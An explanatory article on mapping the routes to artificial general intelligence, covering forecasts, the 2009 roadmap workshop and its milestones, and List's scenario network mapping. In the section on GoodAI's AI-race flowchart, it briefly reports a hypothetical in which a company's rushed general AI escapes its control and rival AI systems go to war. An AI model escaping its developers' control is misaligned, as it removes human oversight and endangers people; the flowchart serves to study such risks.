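# Scenario network mapping and technology maps of the routes to artificial general intelligence

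## Maps, scenarios and forecasts of general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. A technology map of the routes to it is a diagram in which boxes stand for possible future technologies or events and arrows show which lead to which. Researchers draw such maps because they disagree about which line of work will produce general AI, and a forecast that gives only a date doesn't show this disagreement. Scenario network mapping, which Dennis List set out at the University of South Australia in 2005, is one method for drawing them. It developed from scenario planning, the practice of preparing for several possible futures, which began in American military research after the Second World War.

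### What a map has to end in

Every map of this kind ends in a box for general AI, and what has to come before that box depends on how general AI is defined. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It reserves the word superintelligence for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A good deal of that work is physical, so a map that uses the RAND definition probably needs boxes for robotics, which a map that uses the DeepMind definition can leave out.

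Forecast dates vary widely with the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues report, AI researchers gave median dates of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues describe "high-level machine intelligence" inconsistently, in one place as machines that outperform humans at every task and in another as machines that can do most jobs as well as a typical person.

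Forecasters also differ in which stage they forecast. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. A map that ends at the first working system can consist only of technical boxes, but one that continues to deployment or economic change also needs boxes for costs, regulation and firms' willingness to reorganise.

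Some people think AGI, the end box of the map, has already been reached. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, says part of the problem is that people confuse generality with level of intelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google therefore holds that AGI arrived with those early language models. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI long before it was popular, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole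 internet first.

If Agüera y Arcas is right that general AI already exists, a map can only show routes beyond it. Genewein and colleagues describe four such routes (more scale, new technical paradigms, large collectives of AI agents, and AI that improves AI) and note that several could run in parallel. In Bach's view, the map still needs a box for learning from little data. *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, 2019) instead makes "transformative AI", whatever form it takes, the end point, because AI could reshape society without ever reaching human level, for instance as a large collection of specialised services.

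### Timelines, storylines, scenarios and maps

People use the word "forecast" for at least four different products.

A timeline estimates when AGI will arrive, either as a single year or as a spread of probability over many years. In 2020, the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting platform that pools its users' predictions, was about 2070. In early 2026 it was about 2033, though Metaculus's criteria for AGI are easier to meet than many definitions.

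A storyline describes, step by step, one way AI could develop. The best-known example is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025 and which runs from the systems of that year to AI that automates AI research. Sarma and colleagues report that its defenders like it because critics have to name the step they disbelieve. Sceptics reply that a series of plausible steps can be implausible as a whole. Arithmetic supports the sceptics: if each of ten steps has a 90 percent chance once the previous one has happened, the chance that all ten happen is only 35 percent. A storyline can still be useful, but readers should not mistake its plausibility for its probability.

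A set of scenarios describes several separate futures. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, counted more than two dozen definitions of "scenario" and settled on a broad one, in which a scenario is a description of a possible future state, a story of how that state might come about, or both. A scenario's author claims only that it is possible. In the mapping methods, the word can also refer to a single event or technology.

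A technology map shows which developments depend on which others, and the possible routes to a goal. It need not include dates, and it has no single plot. Following one path through the arrows gives a storyline, and attaching dates to the boxes gives a timeline, but neither contains enough information to rebuild the map.

### Nodes, links and routes

In network terms, a box is a node and an arrow is a link (many papers write "edge"). A network whose links all have a direction is a directed graph. A link can stand for a strict prerequisite, as when a surgeon needs an anaesthetic before a long operation, or for a looser causal influence, as when cheaper chips make larger training runs more likely. AI systems that speed up AI research lead to better systems, which speed it up further. A map can show this loop only if its links stand for causal influences, because a loop of strict prerequisites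 would make each step a prerequisite of itself.

The arrows alone don't show whether a step needs everything that leads to it or only one of those things. To catch a flight abroad, a traveller needs a passport, a ticket and a way of getting to the airport. To get to the airport, a train, a taxi or a friend with a car is enough. Both the flight and the trip to the airport would appear on the map as three arrows running into a box. A usable map therefore marks each junction as "all of these are needed" or "any one of these is enough".

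These marks let a reader count the routes. A route is a chain or set of nodes sufficient to reach the end. The traveller has three routes, each combining the passport and ticket with one of the three kinds of transport. If two airlines sell suitable tickets, there are six. A rail strike closes two of the six, and an expired passport closes all of them. A branch point is a question whose answer decides which routes stay open, such as "Are the trains running?"

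Whole brain emulation, the proposal to copy a human brain into software, has the same structure. As Sarma and colleagues summarise it, the 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom has three prerequisites, all of them necessary: a scanner with fine enough resolution, a way to turn the scans into a working model, and computers that can run the model. Emulation itself is an alternative to machine learning, so a failure to build the scanner would close that route but leave the other routes on the map open.

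For machine learning itself, nobody can yet mark the junctions with confidence. Gruetzemacher notes that general AI could in theory come from one algorithm or from a combination of components. Suppose three candidate components each have an even chance of existing by some date, independently of each other. With the same boxes, arrows and estimates on the map, the chance of having general AI by that date is one in eight if it needs all three components and seven in eight if any one is enough.

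Dependency maps of past research are easier to make because the record exists. In *The Scientific Contribution Graph* (2026), a language model lists the knowledge, capabilities and earlier results that each contribution in a scientific paper required, breaking the contribution into smaller parts where necessary. A map of general AI needs the same kind of list for things nobody has built yet.

### From RAND to the two-by-two grid

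Scenario planning grew out of war games. After the Second World War, Herman Kahn and others at RAND, which then worked mainly for the US Air Force, began to write out hypothetical courses of events, at first about nuclear war. SRI, a research institute that helped to formalise the technique, gives the usual account in its page *Scenario planning*, crediting Kahn at RAND. Gruetzemacher dates the RAND work to the 1950s and 1960s, and adds that planners in France independently developed similar techniques in the same years.

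Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005), in *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*, sort the methods that followed into three schools. In the qualitative "intuitive logics" school, a group reasons its way to a few coherent stories. In the quantitative "probabilistic modified trends" school, practitioners extrapolate a trend and then adjust it for events that might change it, or estimate how one event would change the probability of others. The French school, *La Prospective*, combines the two approaches and relies on computer tools.

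The oil company Shell made the intuitive version famous. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, 2005) describes the six scenarios that Shell's planners wrote in 1972, after two decades of steady growth in the industry. They included a disruption of the oil supply and a steep rise in price, and the Arab oil embargo of October 1973 caused both. Pierre Wack, who helped found scenario planning at Shell, concluded that forecasts fail when companies need them most, because forecasters usually assume that the future will resemble the present.

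The episode is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. A planner who writes six scenarios has six chances to match what happens, and two of the three authors who tell the story worked for Shell. They do list misses, including the rise of China and the new scale of global terrorism. They also argue that accuracy is secondary, and that scenarios are useful when they help managers understand the forces at work. That aim is reasonable but hard to check.

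Most organisations now use a two-by-two grid for scenarios. The group picks the two uncertainties it considers most important, draws them as crossing axes, and writes a story for each of the four quadrants. For general AI, the axes might be whether today's methods keep improving with scale and whether one company or many hold the lead. Bishop and colleagues trace this approach to Wack. They catalogue about two dozen alternatives and regret that the grid is so dominant that most practitioners do not know of them.

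The grid is quick to make, and its four stories are easy to remember, but it allows only two questions. A third yes-or-no question would double the number of stories to eight, and ten questions would give 1,024. A team with ten open questions cannot write a story for every combination of answers, but it can draw each question once and join them with arrows. List, who also had other complaints about conventional scenarios, built scenario network mapping to hold many more scenarios than the grid does.

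### Scenario mapping as a class

Gruetzemacher proposed the name "scenario mapping" for the techniques that work in this way. In *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (human-level AI), Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019) define these techniques by two properties. They set no limit on the number of scenarios, and they represent the scenarios as nodes in a directed graph, with causal relations as the links.

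Conventional methods usually yield two to eight scenarios, while a workshop in scenario network mapping typically produces several hundred ideas, which the participants cut down to 30 to 50 for the map. This class of methods also includes cognitive maps, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod introduced in the 1970s to draw what people believe about causes, and fuzzy cognitive maps, which attach numbers to the nodes and links so that a computer can run them. Gruetzemacher added a new method, judgmental distillation mapping, which condenses many forecasts into one map with probabilities over dates.

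In 2019 the case for using any of these methods on general AI rested mostly on how well they seemed to suit the problem. Gruetzemacher and Paradice wrote that nobody had yet made a true map of the routes, meaning a directed graph. Gruetzemacher called scenario network mapping relatively obscure and little used in practice. Practitioners had mainly used this class of methods to study the forces around a technology, such as markets and the pace of related research, and seldom to study its technical components. Gruetzemacher and Paradice concede this but argue that general AI is unusual enough to justify the new use.

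### When a map is worth its cost

Maps take a lot of expert time to make. Based on six case studies, List recommends four half-day workshops with about 20 experts, which adds up to 40 working days, not counting the time needed to draw the final map. A survey takes perhaps an hour of each expert's time, and a trend line may need only one analyst and a table of past results.

Gruetzemacher argues for maps but grants that simple extrapolation of past trends is often correct, and cites studies in which statistical forecasts of technology outperformed those from other methods. Planners with a short horizon should start with extrapolation when a good measure exists and has moved steadily for years. An electricity company that wants to know how much power data centres will draw in two years, for example, has little use for a map of rival theories of intelligence. Surveys instead show how much experts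 disagree and, when researchers repeat them, which way expert opinion is moving.

A map becomes useful when several rival routes are open and there is little past data on them. Statistical methods work poorly in that situation, and a survey combines forecasts that assume different routes. Two experts may both answer "2040", one because they expect faster chips and the other because they expect an algorithm that nobody has invented yet, and the median answer doesn't show this difference.

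Even then, nobody needs the map unless a decision depends on the route. Sarma and colleagues make a related complaint about forecasts in general, that an official who is told an event has a 20 percent chance learns little about whether a given policy would change that chance. They recommend conditional questions, such as how the outlook would change with a different level of investment. The route would matter, for example, to a government that plans to monitor general AI by counting advanced chips. The plan can work if every open route requires enormous training runs. But if one route needs only a new algorithm and modest hardware, general AI could arrive while the chip count stayed flat, and the government would need a different kind of warning.

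## Choosing what the map shows, and what the 2009 roadmap teaches

A mapmaker has to decide what the boxes stand for before drawing any arrows. In past attempts to map the routes to general AI, they have stood for milestones, technologies or social events. A milestone is an achievement an observer can check, such as a robot making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. A technology is something people build or discover, such as a learning algorithm. A social event is something people or institutions do, such as a company releasing a system before it has finished testing.

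### Technology roadmaps

The best-known attempt, a 2009 workshop, began from technology roadmapping, a method companies use to plan what to develop next. *Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia and Bray, 1997), a guide from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, divides the work into three phases.

In the preliminary phase, the people who control the money agree that they have a problem a roadmap could solve, and they set its scope. The second phase produces the roadmap in seven steps, which Garcia and Bray illustrate with the example of a fuel-efficient car. The participants choose the product. They set requirements with dated targets, such as 60 miles per gallon by 2000 and 80 by 2005. They pick the technology areas that could help, such as materials and engine controls, and turn the car's targets into targets for each area, such as a maximum weight. Then they list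 the technologies that might meet those targets and estimate when each will mature, recommend which to pursue, and write a report. In the follow-up phase, a much larger group criticises the draft, the sponsors turn it into projects, and both groups revise the roadmap as the technologies change.

Garcia and Bray say the critical step in roadmapping is agreeing on common product needs. If the agreed target is a car that gets 80 miles per gallon, an engineer can compare a lighter body with a better engine by how much each improves mileage. The group can pursue several competing technologies and set the points at which it will choose one, as long as all of them are meant to meet the same target.

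The semiconductor industry is the standard success story for technology roadmaps. Chip makers competed on their designs but shared the same manufacturing problems, so they could plan the manufacturing together. Their roadmap had the smallest feature on a chip shrinking from 0.5 microns in 1992 to 0.1 in 2007, in three-year steps, and it divided the work among 11 technical areas. For lithography, the printing of circuit patterns, the options included X-rays, electron beams and ion projection, each with projected performance at various dates. Sandia National Laboratories' *Introduction to technology roadmapping* describes the process, which led up to a workshop in 1992, as a success. The industry kept the roadmap going for a quarter of a century, with sponsors in Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States. That is good evidence that companies found it useful, though not that chips improved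 faster because of it.

The semiconductor industry gave up its common roadmap once it was no longer obvious what the next product should be. For decades everyone had known that it should be a chip with smaller parts. In February 2016 *The chips are down for Moore's law* (2016), an article in *Nature*, reported that the industry would soon abandon its pursuit of Moore's law, the pattern in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Five months later the Semiconductor Industry Association's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors Examines Next 15 Years of Chip Innovation* (2016) announced the roadmap's final edition and cited changing research needs.

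### The 2009 workshop

Researchers on general AI have never had a shared target of that sort. In October 2009, Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel nevertheless selected 13 experts whose main research was general AI and brought them to the University of Tennessee to draw a roadmap. The organizers hoped for a series of milestones along one agreed path. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) describes what the group produced instead.

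The group had trouble defining both the roadmap's destination and its starting point. For the destination, they borrowed a goal from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, who wanted general-purpose systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do for pay. The starting point was harder to define because each approach to AI implied a different one. The group settled on human development, from birth to adulthood, as a neutral scale.

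This decision gave the map its two axes. The vertical axis shows the psychologist Jean Piaget's four stages of development: sensing and moving (birth to 2 years), forming mental images and using language (2 to 6), reasoning about classes and numbers (6 to adolescence), and reasoning about hypothetical events (adolescence onwards). The horizontal axis uses three ideas from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who stressed the social side of development: internalisation, in which a child's speech turns into silent thought; the "zone of proximal development", which is what a child can do with help but not yet alone; and the tools, such as books and calculators, that people inherit from their culture.

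The horizontal axis is the weaker of the two. Piaget's stages follow one another, but people have a zone of proximal development throughout life, as an adult learning to drive does. It is therefore unclear what moving from left to right across the map measures.

The group placed scenarios on this grid, defining a scenario as a set of tasks in a specified environment. Adams and colleagues mention seven scenarios but describe only six under separate headings. Gruetzemacher and Paradice count Nilsson's employment test, which sits at the top corner of the map, as the seventh.

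| Scenario | What the system must do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| General video-game learning | Learn to win many different games, including some that its developers have not seen | It gets the picture, the sound, a controller and the score, but no access to the game's code |
| Preschool learning | Show the kind of thinking a young child shows with blocks, balls and other people | It has a robot body or a virtual one |
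| Reading comprehension | Work through the school reading curriculum and pass its assessments | It starts with picture books and ends by judging the author's purpose and fairness |
| Story or scene comprehension | Retell a story in another form, such as film, or put a film into words | Children can take the same test for comparison |
| School learning | Keep up with a real high school class, as a character on a screen | Hidden staff may do the seeing and hearing for it |
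| Wozniak test | Enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee to the householder's taste | It may ask questions but gets no physical help |
| Nilsson's employment test | Learn any of the jobs people do for pay | It must be one teachable system, not a collection of special-purpose ones |

The coffee test takes its name from Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, who had doubted that a robot would ever pass it.

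The group also listed 14 areas of competence, including memory, planning, emotion and social interaction, and wanted each scenario's tasks to cover all of them so that the tests wouldn't be too narrow. In one task for the virtual preschool, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam watches. Sam leaves the room, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. The system has to say where Sam will think the ball is.

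Adams and colleagues saw that a developer could beat a long list of tasks with what they call a "big switch statement", in which a simple selector picks the right narrow program for each task. They guarded against this by using broad families of tasks and settings that the developer can't know in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool. The participant who proposed the coffee test also relied on cost, explaining in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* that anyone who only wanted coffee from a robot would build a coffee maker into it, so only a general learner is worth sending into strangers' kitchens. This argument is weaker once a test is famous, because a company might then pay a good deal just to pass it.

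### Why the workshop drew no route

The finished map has no arrows because, as Adams and colleagues explain, different approaches pursue the same competences in very different orders. Researchers in developmental robotics and deep learning often assumed that perception and movement should come first, while those who favoured logic tended to start with language and inference. Any order would have favoured some participants over others. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, also found that experts at a general AI conference in 2009 disagreed strongly about the timing and order of milestones.

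Gruetzemacher and Paradice put it more bluntly in *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*, saying that the participants each argued for a roadmap that suited their own system. Goertzel and Gino Yu later published their own roadmap in *From here to AGI*. It starts from the partly built "cognitive architectures" of the time (designs for a whole artificial mind) and develops applications in several areas at once.

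Another difficulty, and the main one according to the Foresight Institute's account, was that nobody knew how intelligence works, which parts of it are essential, or whether it rests on a few powerful principles or on many tricks. Without that knowledge, nobody could plan a route to artificial general intelligence.

After the 2009 workshop, Goertzel compared general AI to a mountain peak with many paths up, where climbers can't tell which path is easiest until they reach the top. Gruetzemacher and Paradice take the workshop's failure as the best evidence for scenario mapping, which they propose as the remedy. This evidence is weak, since the failure of one method doesn't show that another will work. Still, a network would have let the participants draw their competing orders side by side instead of having to leave the order out.

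### Half the map in ten years

In 2019 Gruetzemacher and Paradice checked the map against a decade of progress. They judged that advances in games called 43.75 percent of it into question, because AI had arguably reached the milestones in that part. Including the new language models raised the total to over 50 percent. They warned that it would be extreme either to treat these numbers as realistic indicators of progress toward general AI or to dismiss them altogether.

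The warning was needed because area on this map means very little. Piaget's first stage lasts two years and his second lasts four, yet each gets one row. If someone redrew the rows in proportion to years, the share of the map that AI had covered would change without any change in AI systems. Gruetzemacher and Paradice don't explain how they arrived at 43.75 percent, but it is exactly seven sixteenths, which suggests that they divided the diagram into 16 squares and counted.

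The game results also fell short of the scenario, which called for a system that could learn a wide range of games. The scenario's goal was explicitly not human-level play at any one of them. Among the systems they cite, DeepMind's AlphaStar played only StarCraft II. The 2015 system that learned dozens of Atari games used the same algorithm throughout but trained a separate network for each game.

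Adding results from different systems creates a further problem. Adams and colleagues offered a rough scale: doing well on tasks covering 25 percent of the competence areas would be interesting, 50 percent would be very substantial progress, and 90 percent would be almost there. But they had in mind one system performing across several scenarios. A total that combines one program's results on games with another's on reading describes the equivalent of a big switch statement, in which a separate program handles each task.

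The scale is doubtful even for a single system. If the last tenth of the competences depends on a discovery nobody has made, a system at 90 percent could be decades from the goal.

### The seven milestones in late 2026

Language models have since passed the reading scenario by any ordinary standard. They read picture books and novels, answer questions about them and criticise the author's aims. AI systems have also passed most of the story and scene scenario, since models now describe films in words and video generators turn written stories into film. These models learned from an enormous quantity of text and images at once rather than by working through a curriculum, and that material probably included many of the school tests.

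School learning has been only partly achieved. Current models answer high school exam questions better than most students, but Adams and colleagues also wanted surveys of the agent's classmates and a measure of whether its presence helped them learn, which exam scores don't provide.

The preschool scenario includes both mental and physical tasks, and a task that tests something important in a child may test very little in a machine. A language model easily answers the question about Sam and the ball, but the puzzle is so well known that a right answer proves little. In one task from the robot version, a teacher moves the robot's body into a position, and the robot must stand up straight and then return to that position. An engineer could program the robot to do this by recording its joint angles.

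Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, came closer to the video-game scenario than the systems of 2019 did. It works from the screen with a virtual keyboard and mouse, and it can act in games it was not trained on. But its users tell it in words what to do, while a contestant in the 2009 scenario has to discover the aim of the game from its score.

The nearest precedent for the Wozniak coffee test is π0.5, a robot control model from the company Physical Intelligence. In 2025 it controlled robots that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data. The test also requires a conversation at the door, an unfamiliar coffee maker and a householder with no connection to the team, so a robot that serves coffee from a machine its builders installed does not pass.

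Nilsson's test is the hardest to judge. It concerns whether most paid tasks *could* be automated, so the number of people still in work doesn't show whether it has been passed, since firms may be slow to use technology that already exists. But a great many paid tasks involve physical work in places not set up for robots, and until robots can do those tasks reliably, a claim to have passed the test looks premature.

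These results showed something about the route, mostly in hindsight. The 2009 grid places preschool below school, but AI could answer exam questions well before it could handle blocks as reliably as a child. These systems used deep learning, whose supporters had often expected perception and movement to come first. The workshop was right not to fix an order. Adams and colleagues also mention the argument that a machine can reach general intelligence only by developing in a body like ours. AI managed reading and exams without one, though general AI as a whole might still need it.

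The milestones on the 2009 map described what success might look like, but they gave no help in predicting how it would be reached. The map had no box for very large collections of text, for the graphics chips that made it practical to train on them, or for the transformer, the 2017 network design that modern language models are built on. A funder using the map to decide which research to support would not have learned that any of these mattered.

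### Lists of components

Two later papers, both summarised by Gruetzemacher and Paradice, include more of the technology. *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, by Tomas Mikolov, Armand Joulin and Marco Baroni (2016), sets out a training programme for a machine that starts with no knowledge. In a simulated "kindergarten", a scripted teacher sets tasks and rewards the machine, which learns language and then uses it to learn other things. Mikolov and colleagues name further requirements, including long-term memory and the ability to combine old skills into new ones, but make no concrete proposal for building them.

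*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, by Brenden Lake and colleagues (2017), argues against a blank start. Lake and colleagues want machines to have a basic grasp of how objects behave and that other people have minds, as infants do very early. They also want machines to build new ideas from parts, reason about causes, learn how to learn, and quickly use the resulting models.

The dispute about the blank start is a real branch point that a map could show, but neither paper shows it, because neither has arrows. Lake and colleagues' list also mixes abilities, such as a grasp of how objects behave, with ways of building a system, such as model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system plans with an internal model of its surroundings. A map should keep these apart, because an ability might come from any of several designs. If both appear as technologies, the map may show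 a part as missing when another part would have supplied it. Learning how to learn is an example. Large language models turned out to pick up new tasks from a few examples in their input, although their developers had trained them mainly to predict the next word.

### A flowchart of the race

The AI Roadmap Institute's flowchart shows decisions and their consequences and leaves out the technology. GoodAI's *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018) explains the chart, which follows an imaginary company, C1, through three scenarios. In one, C1 fears that its rivals are close behind, releases general AI before making sure it is safe, and loses control of it. In another, developers work on safety, either together in a worldwide body named "United AI" or each in secret. In the third, narrow AI gradually develops into general AI. The outcomes, marked in traffic-light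 colours, range from an economy of abundance to a war between rival AI systems. In one branch, C1 quietly leaves Earth to explore the universe.

This chart has the arrows that the other attempts lack, and Gruetzemacher and Paradice thought it might be the closest existing example of what they wanted. It can help a government or a company think about what to do if a rival seems to be ahead, but not judge whether the rival's method will work, because general AI simply appears in the chart where the scenario requires it. GoodAI concludes that cooperation between the main developers is one of the keys to avoiding disaster. That may well be true, but the chart offers no independent evidence for it, because the people who drew the arrows built that conclusion into them.

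### A rule for choosing nodes

What the nodes represent should depend on the decision the map is meant to inform. Someone who wants to know which routes to general AI are open needs a map of technologies. A technology should be included if somebody could set out to build it and at least one route would be closed without it. "Long-term memory that a system can update as it works" might qualify, but "understands the world" doesn't because it describes the goal. Social events should be included when the user's decision depends on what other people will do, as it does for a regulator worried about a race to build general AI.

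Milestones are still useful, but they belong in their own layer, as Gruetzemacher and Paradice propose, with links to the technologies that could produce them. The most useful are those that some routes would reach much sooner than others. Suppose exactly one of two routes is open, and a planner thinks each is equally likely to be the open one. If a robot would have an 80 percent chance of passing the coffee test by 2030 on either route, a pass by then doesn't change the planner's estimate. If the chance is 80 percent on the first route and 20 percent on the second, a pass by then raises the probability that the first route is open from 50 to 80 percent.

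## How scenario network mapping works

List designed scenario network mapping for organisations and social questions, such as the future of a club or the course of a war. The nodes in its maps are events, and many of its exercises concern what different groups of people want.

The method grew partly out of project evaluation. *Combining program logic with scenario networks* (List, 2004) joined scenario planning to program logic, in which evaluators set out how a project's activities should lead to its intended results. List wanted the combined method to handle conflicting goals and many interested parties, which program logic does not handle well. List's doctoral thesis, *Scenario network mapping* (2005), then developed the method through action research, in which a researcher tries a method with real groups and revises it based on what happens.

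### Two complaints about conventional scenarios

A conventional set usually has three or four scenarios, each five to ten pages long. List (2007), in *From scenario planning to scenario network mapping*, complains that the scenarios are not linked to one another and that the sets are slow to make and hard to revise.

List illustrates the first complaint with a 1997 study in which Doug Randall imagined the internet of the year 2000. Randall picked two uncertainties, whether people would use the internet interactively or passively and whether it would have mass or minority appeal, and wrote a scenario for each combination.

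| | Mass use | Minority use |
|---|---|---|
| **Interactive** | "Web Worlds": popular entertainment, such as multiplayer games | "Wild wild web": a chaotic and lawless place that puts many people off |
| **Passive** | "Crumbling walls": the equivalent of television programmes online | "Nano-segmentation": information for specialised interests |

All four came true at once. List concludes that Randall's four possible futures were really just four categories of things on the web.

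Randall's choice of axes caused part of the trouble. The same person can play a game online in the morning and watch a programme in the evening, so the two answers on each axis don't exclude each other. A planner who used the price of oil as an axis would avoid this problem, because the price can't be above and below 100 dollars at the same time. But List says that Randall's case is not unusual, and social questions often have several answers that are true together. In a network, two of Randall's scenarios could both happen, and one could help to cause the other. For example, households might pay for faster connections to play multiplayer games, which would make online television practical.

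The second complaint is about time and money. According to List, Shell takes more than a year to develop a set of scenarios, and planners may have to start again after an unexpected event. The complaint about slowness applies less to the two-by-two grid, which List says has simple instructions and can be used without an expert, of whom there are only a few hundred in the world. Both methods produce scenarios that are hard to revise, because changing one assumption in a ten-page story can upset the rest. List therefore has the group write many more scenarios in much less detail, so that it can replace one without changing the others.

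### The event tree

The basic unit of the method is the event tree, which has a central event, a hierarchy of causes on one side and a hierarchy of outcomes on the other. List adapted it from ZOPP, a planning method of the German aid agency GTZ whose German name means "goal-oriented project planning". Planners who use ZOPP draw a "problem tree", with a social problem as the trunk, its causes as the roots and its effects as the branches. List replaced the problem with a possible event and laid the tree on its side, so that time runs from left to right.

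The replacement makes the tree more speculative. Planners can check whether a suggested cause of an existing social problem is real, but the group has to imagine both the causes and the outcomes of an event that may never happen.

Suppose a group is discussing a small town's future, and someone suggests that the local hospital might close its maternity ward. The group writes "maternity ward closes" in the middle of a sheet of paper. To the left, it writes the direct causes: there are too few births for the staff to keep up their skills, nobody has applied to replace two midwives who are about to retire, and the health authority needs to save money. It then looks for the causes of those causes. Births might have fallen because a factory closed and young families left, so the group writes "factory closes" further to the left.

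The group writes the direct outcomes on the right. Women in labour have to travel 60 kilometres to the next hospital, and angry residents form a protest group. The group writes the indirect outcomes further to the right. Some couples who want children move away, and the protest group wins seats on the town council.

List insists that every event has several causes and that few events lead to just one outcome, so a group that has found one cause should keep looking. Some causes produce an event only in combination. List compares them to the military rule that a successful attack requires opportunity, capability and intention. In the town, the need to save money might not close a busy ward, and a fall in births might not close a well-funded one, but the two together could. The group should mark on the tree that both are needed.

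Trees join where an outcome in one is a cause in another. The departure of couples who want children could be a cause in a second tree, whose central event is the closure of the primary school. Their departure would also reduce births, which was one of the causes of the ward's closure. Since time runs from left to right, the group would draw this as a new event, "births fall again", further to the right.

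### Working from both ends

List's four half-day workshops can take place up to a week apart. Gruetzemacher and Paradice give an outline of the exercises.

| Workshop | What the participants work on |
|---|---|
| 1. Influences from past and present | Unfinished business, what they are proud of and sorry about, the recent past, the stakeholders, and their goals |
| 2. Generating possibilities | Consequences of the present, paths to the future, and the events along them |
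| 3. Mapping paths to the future | Grouping and linking the event trees, then checking the map and putting it on a computer |
| 4. Revealing the underlying layers | Turning event trees into scenarios, then finding the influences, visions and worldviews behind them |

The first workshop covers the past because people often disagree about the present. One resident may think the factory has closed for good while another expects it to reopen. List lets a map start from several "presents" and suggests starting it in the recent past if the current situation is unclear.

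The participants then build the network in three stages. In the first, they draw a futures wheel, a technique Jerome Glenn described in 1972, for each present. They write the starting situation at the hub, its direct consequences in a ring around it, and the consequences of those in a second ring. This produces the same kind of material as the right-hand side of an event tree.

In the second stage, called backcasting, the participants choose some endpoints at the target date and work back from each to the present. If the endpoint is a town with twice as many young families, they work out what would have to happen shortly before that, perhaps the construction of 300 cheap houses, and then what would have to happen before the houses could be built. The result resembles the left-hand side of an event tree.

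List used this stage with a group of service clubs, whose members do voluntary work for their communities. The participants proposed three routes: minimal change, a business-like rationalisation, and a transformation that would apply the clubs' original purpose afresh. They largely agreed about the present, and the three endpoints were similar, but the paths from the present to those endpoints were quite distinct. Scenarios that described only the end states could easily have left out this disagreement.

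In the third stage, participants make event trees for things that might happen along the way, fit them into the network where they seem most relevant or most likely to cause trouble, and then link the trees.

Idil Gaziulusoy, Carol Boyle and Ron McDowall of the University of Auckland, who later adapted List's method for manufacturers, explain why planners need to work in both directions. Their paper for NZSSES (2008), a New Zealand conference on sustainability engineering, repeats an earlier argument by Gaziulusoy and Boyle. Planners who only work back from a desired future may overlook obstacles built into the present system. Those who only work forward, one strict cause at a time, may find few paths, and perhaps none that reach beyond the medium term. For example, town planners working back from cheap houses could forget that one landowner controls all the building land, while planners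 working forward from a closed factory might never think of the houses.

### From 200 events to 40 or 50

A mapping exercise typically collects about 200 events. List finds this too many for people to comprehend, so the participants combine them into 40 or 50 larger scenarios, averaging four or five events each.

Merging also shortens the discussion, because the participants next have to examine every link. If each event has two arrows leaving it, a map of 200 events has 400 links, and discussing each link for five minutes would take more than 33 hours. A map of 45 merged events would have 90 links, which would take seven and a half hours, or less than two if four small groups shared the work.

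Merging events reduces the number of boxes, but it can hide which event leads to a later one. The town's group might combine the closure of the maternity ward, the loss of the ambulance station and shorter hours at the pharmacy into "the town loses health services". But only the closure of the maternity ward gives couples who want children a strong reason to leave. A reader who sees only the merged box may think that shorter pharmacy hours would empty the primary school. It is safer to merge events only when they have similar causes and similar outcomes, even if the map ends up with 60 boxes.

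### Who would act, and why

List bases the links on the principle that people drive the human future. For every arrow, the participants discuss "How exactly would event A lead to event B?" They name a group of people who could make it happen, the means those people could use, and why they would do it.

In the town example, one arrow runs from the closure of the ward to the departure of couples who want children. The couples could rent a home near the larger hospital, and they would do so because they fear a long drive during labour. If the participants could think of nobody with both the means and a reason to act, they would have grounds to remove the arrow.

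The answers form a second layer of motives and intentions beneath the events. This layer usually has fewer items than the map has links, because one group's motive can explain many events. The participants can use the motives to think of events they had missed. For instance, if the health authority would close a ward to save money, it might also shut the emergency department at night, and the participants can add that to the map if it seems important.

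The bottom layer holds the worldview, values and perceptions, including mistaken ones, that give rise to each group's motives. The health authority's managers may believe that large hospitals are safer for mothers, while residents see the ward as proof that the town has a future. Some couples may overestimate the danger of the drive, and better information could keep them in the town even if the ward closed. List notes that this part of the process resembles Causal Layered Analysis, Sohail Inayatullah's technique for finding the beliefs behind public events.

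List holds that the deeper layers change more slowly. Events happen quickly, intentions change less quickly, and values normally change only with a new generation. If that is right, the bottom layer is the most stable part of the map, and participants can work upwards from it to futures they would not otherwise have imagined. The rule is rough, since a war or an epidemic can change people's values within months.

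These questions suit links that depend on human decisions. They fit physical links less well, because a flood can close a road without anyone having a motive. Technological links fall in between. A better lens makes a sharper telescope possible whatever anyone wants, but someone still has to decide to build one.

### Parts within parts

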